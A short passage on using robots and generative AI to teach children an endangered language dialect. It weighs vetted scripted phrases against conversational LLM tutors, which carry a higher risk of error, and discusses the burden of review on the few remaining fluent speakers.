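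These robots are much simpler than a chatbot. Their programmed phrases can't answer an unexpected question, but a fluent speaker can check each one before any child hears it. This matters a lot in a language with few speakers, because a child who learns a wrong word from a machine may meet nobody who can correct it. The robots are also aimed at children, who have to learn a language for it to survive. To show that the robots work, someone would need to compare what these children can say after a year with what similar children without a robot can say.

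Generative AI could offer more conversation, but with a higher risk of error. *Hire a Linguist!* (2024) gave an LLM linguistic descriptions of eight endangered or low-resource languages. Because the researchers had little access to native speakers, they could run some tests only in Manchu, a language of northeastern China. The same shortage would limit a conversational tutor for Boyer's dialect. Its few remaining fluent speakers would have to check the tutor's sentences, which would take time they could spend talking with children.
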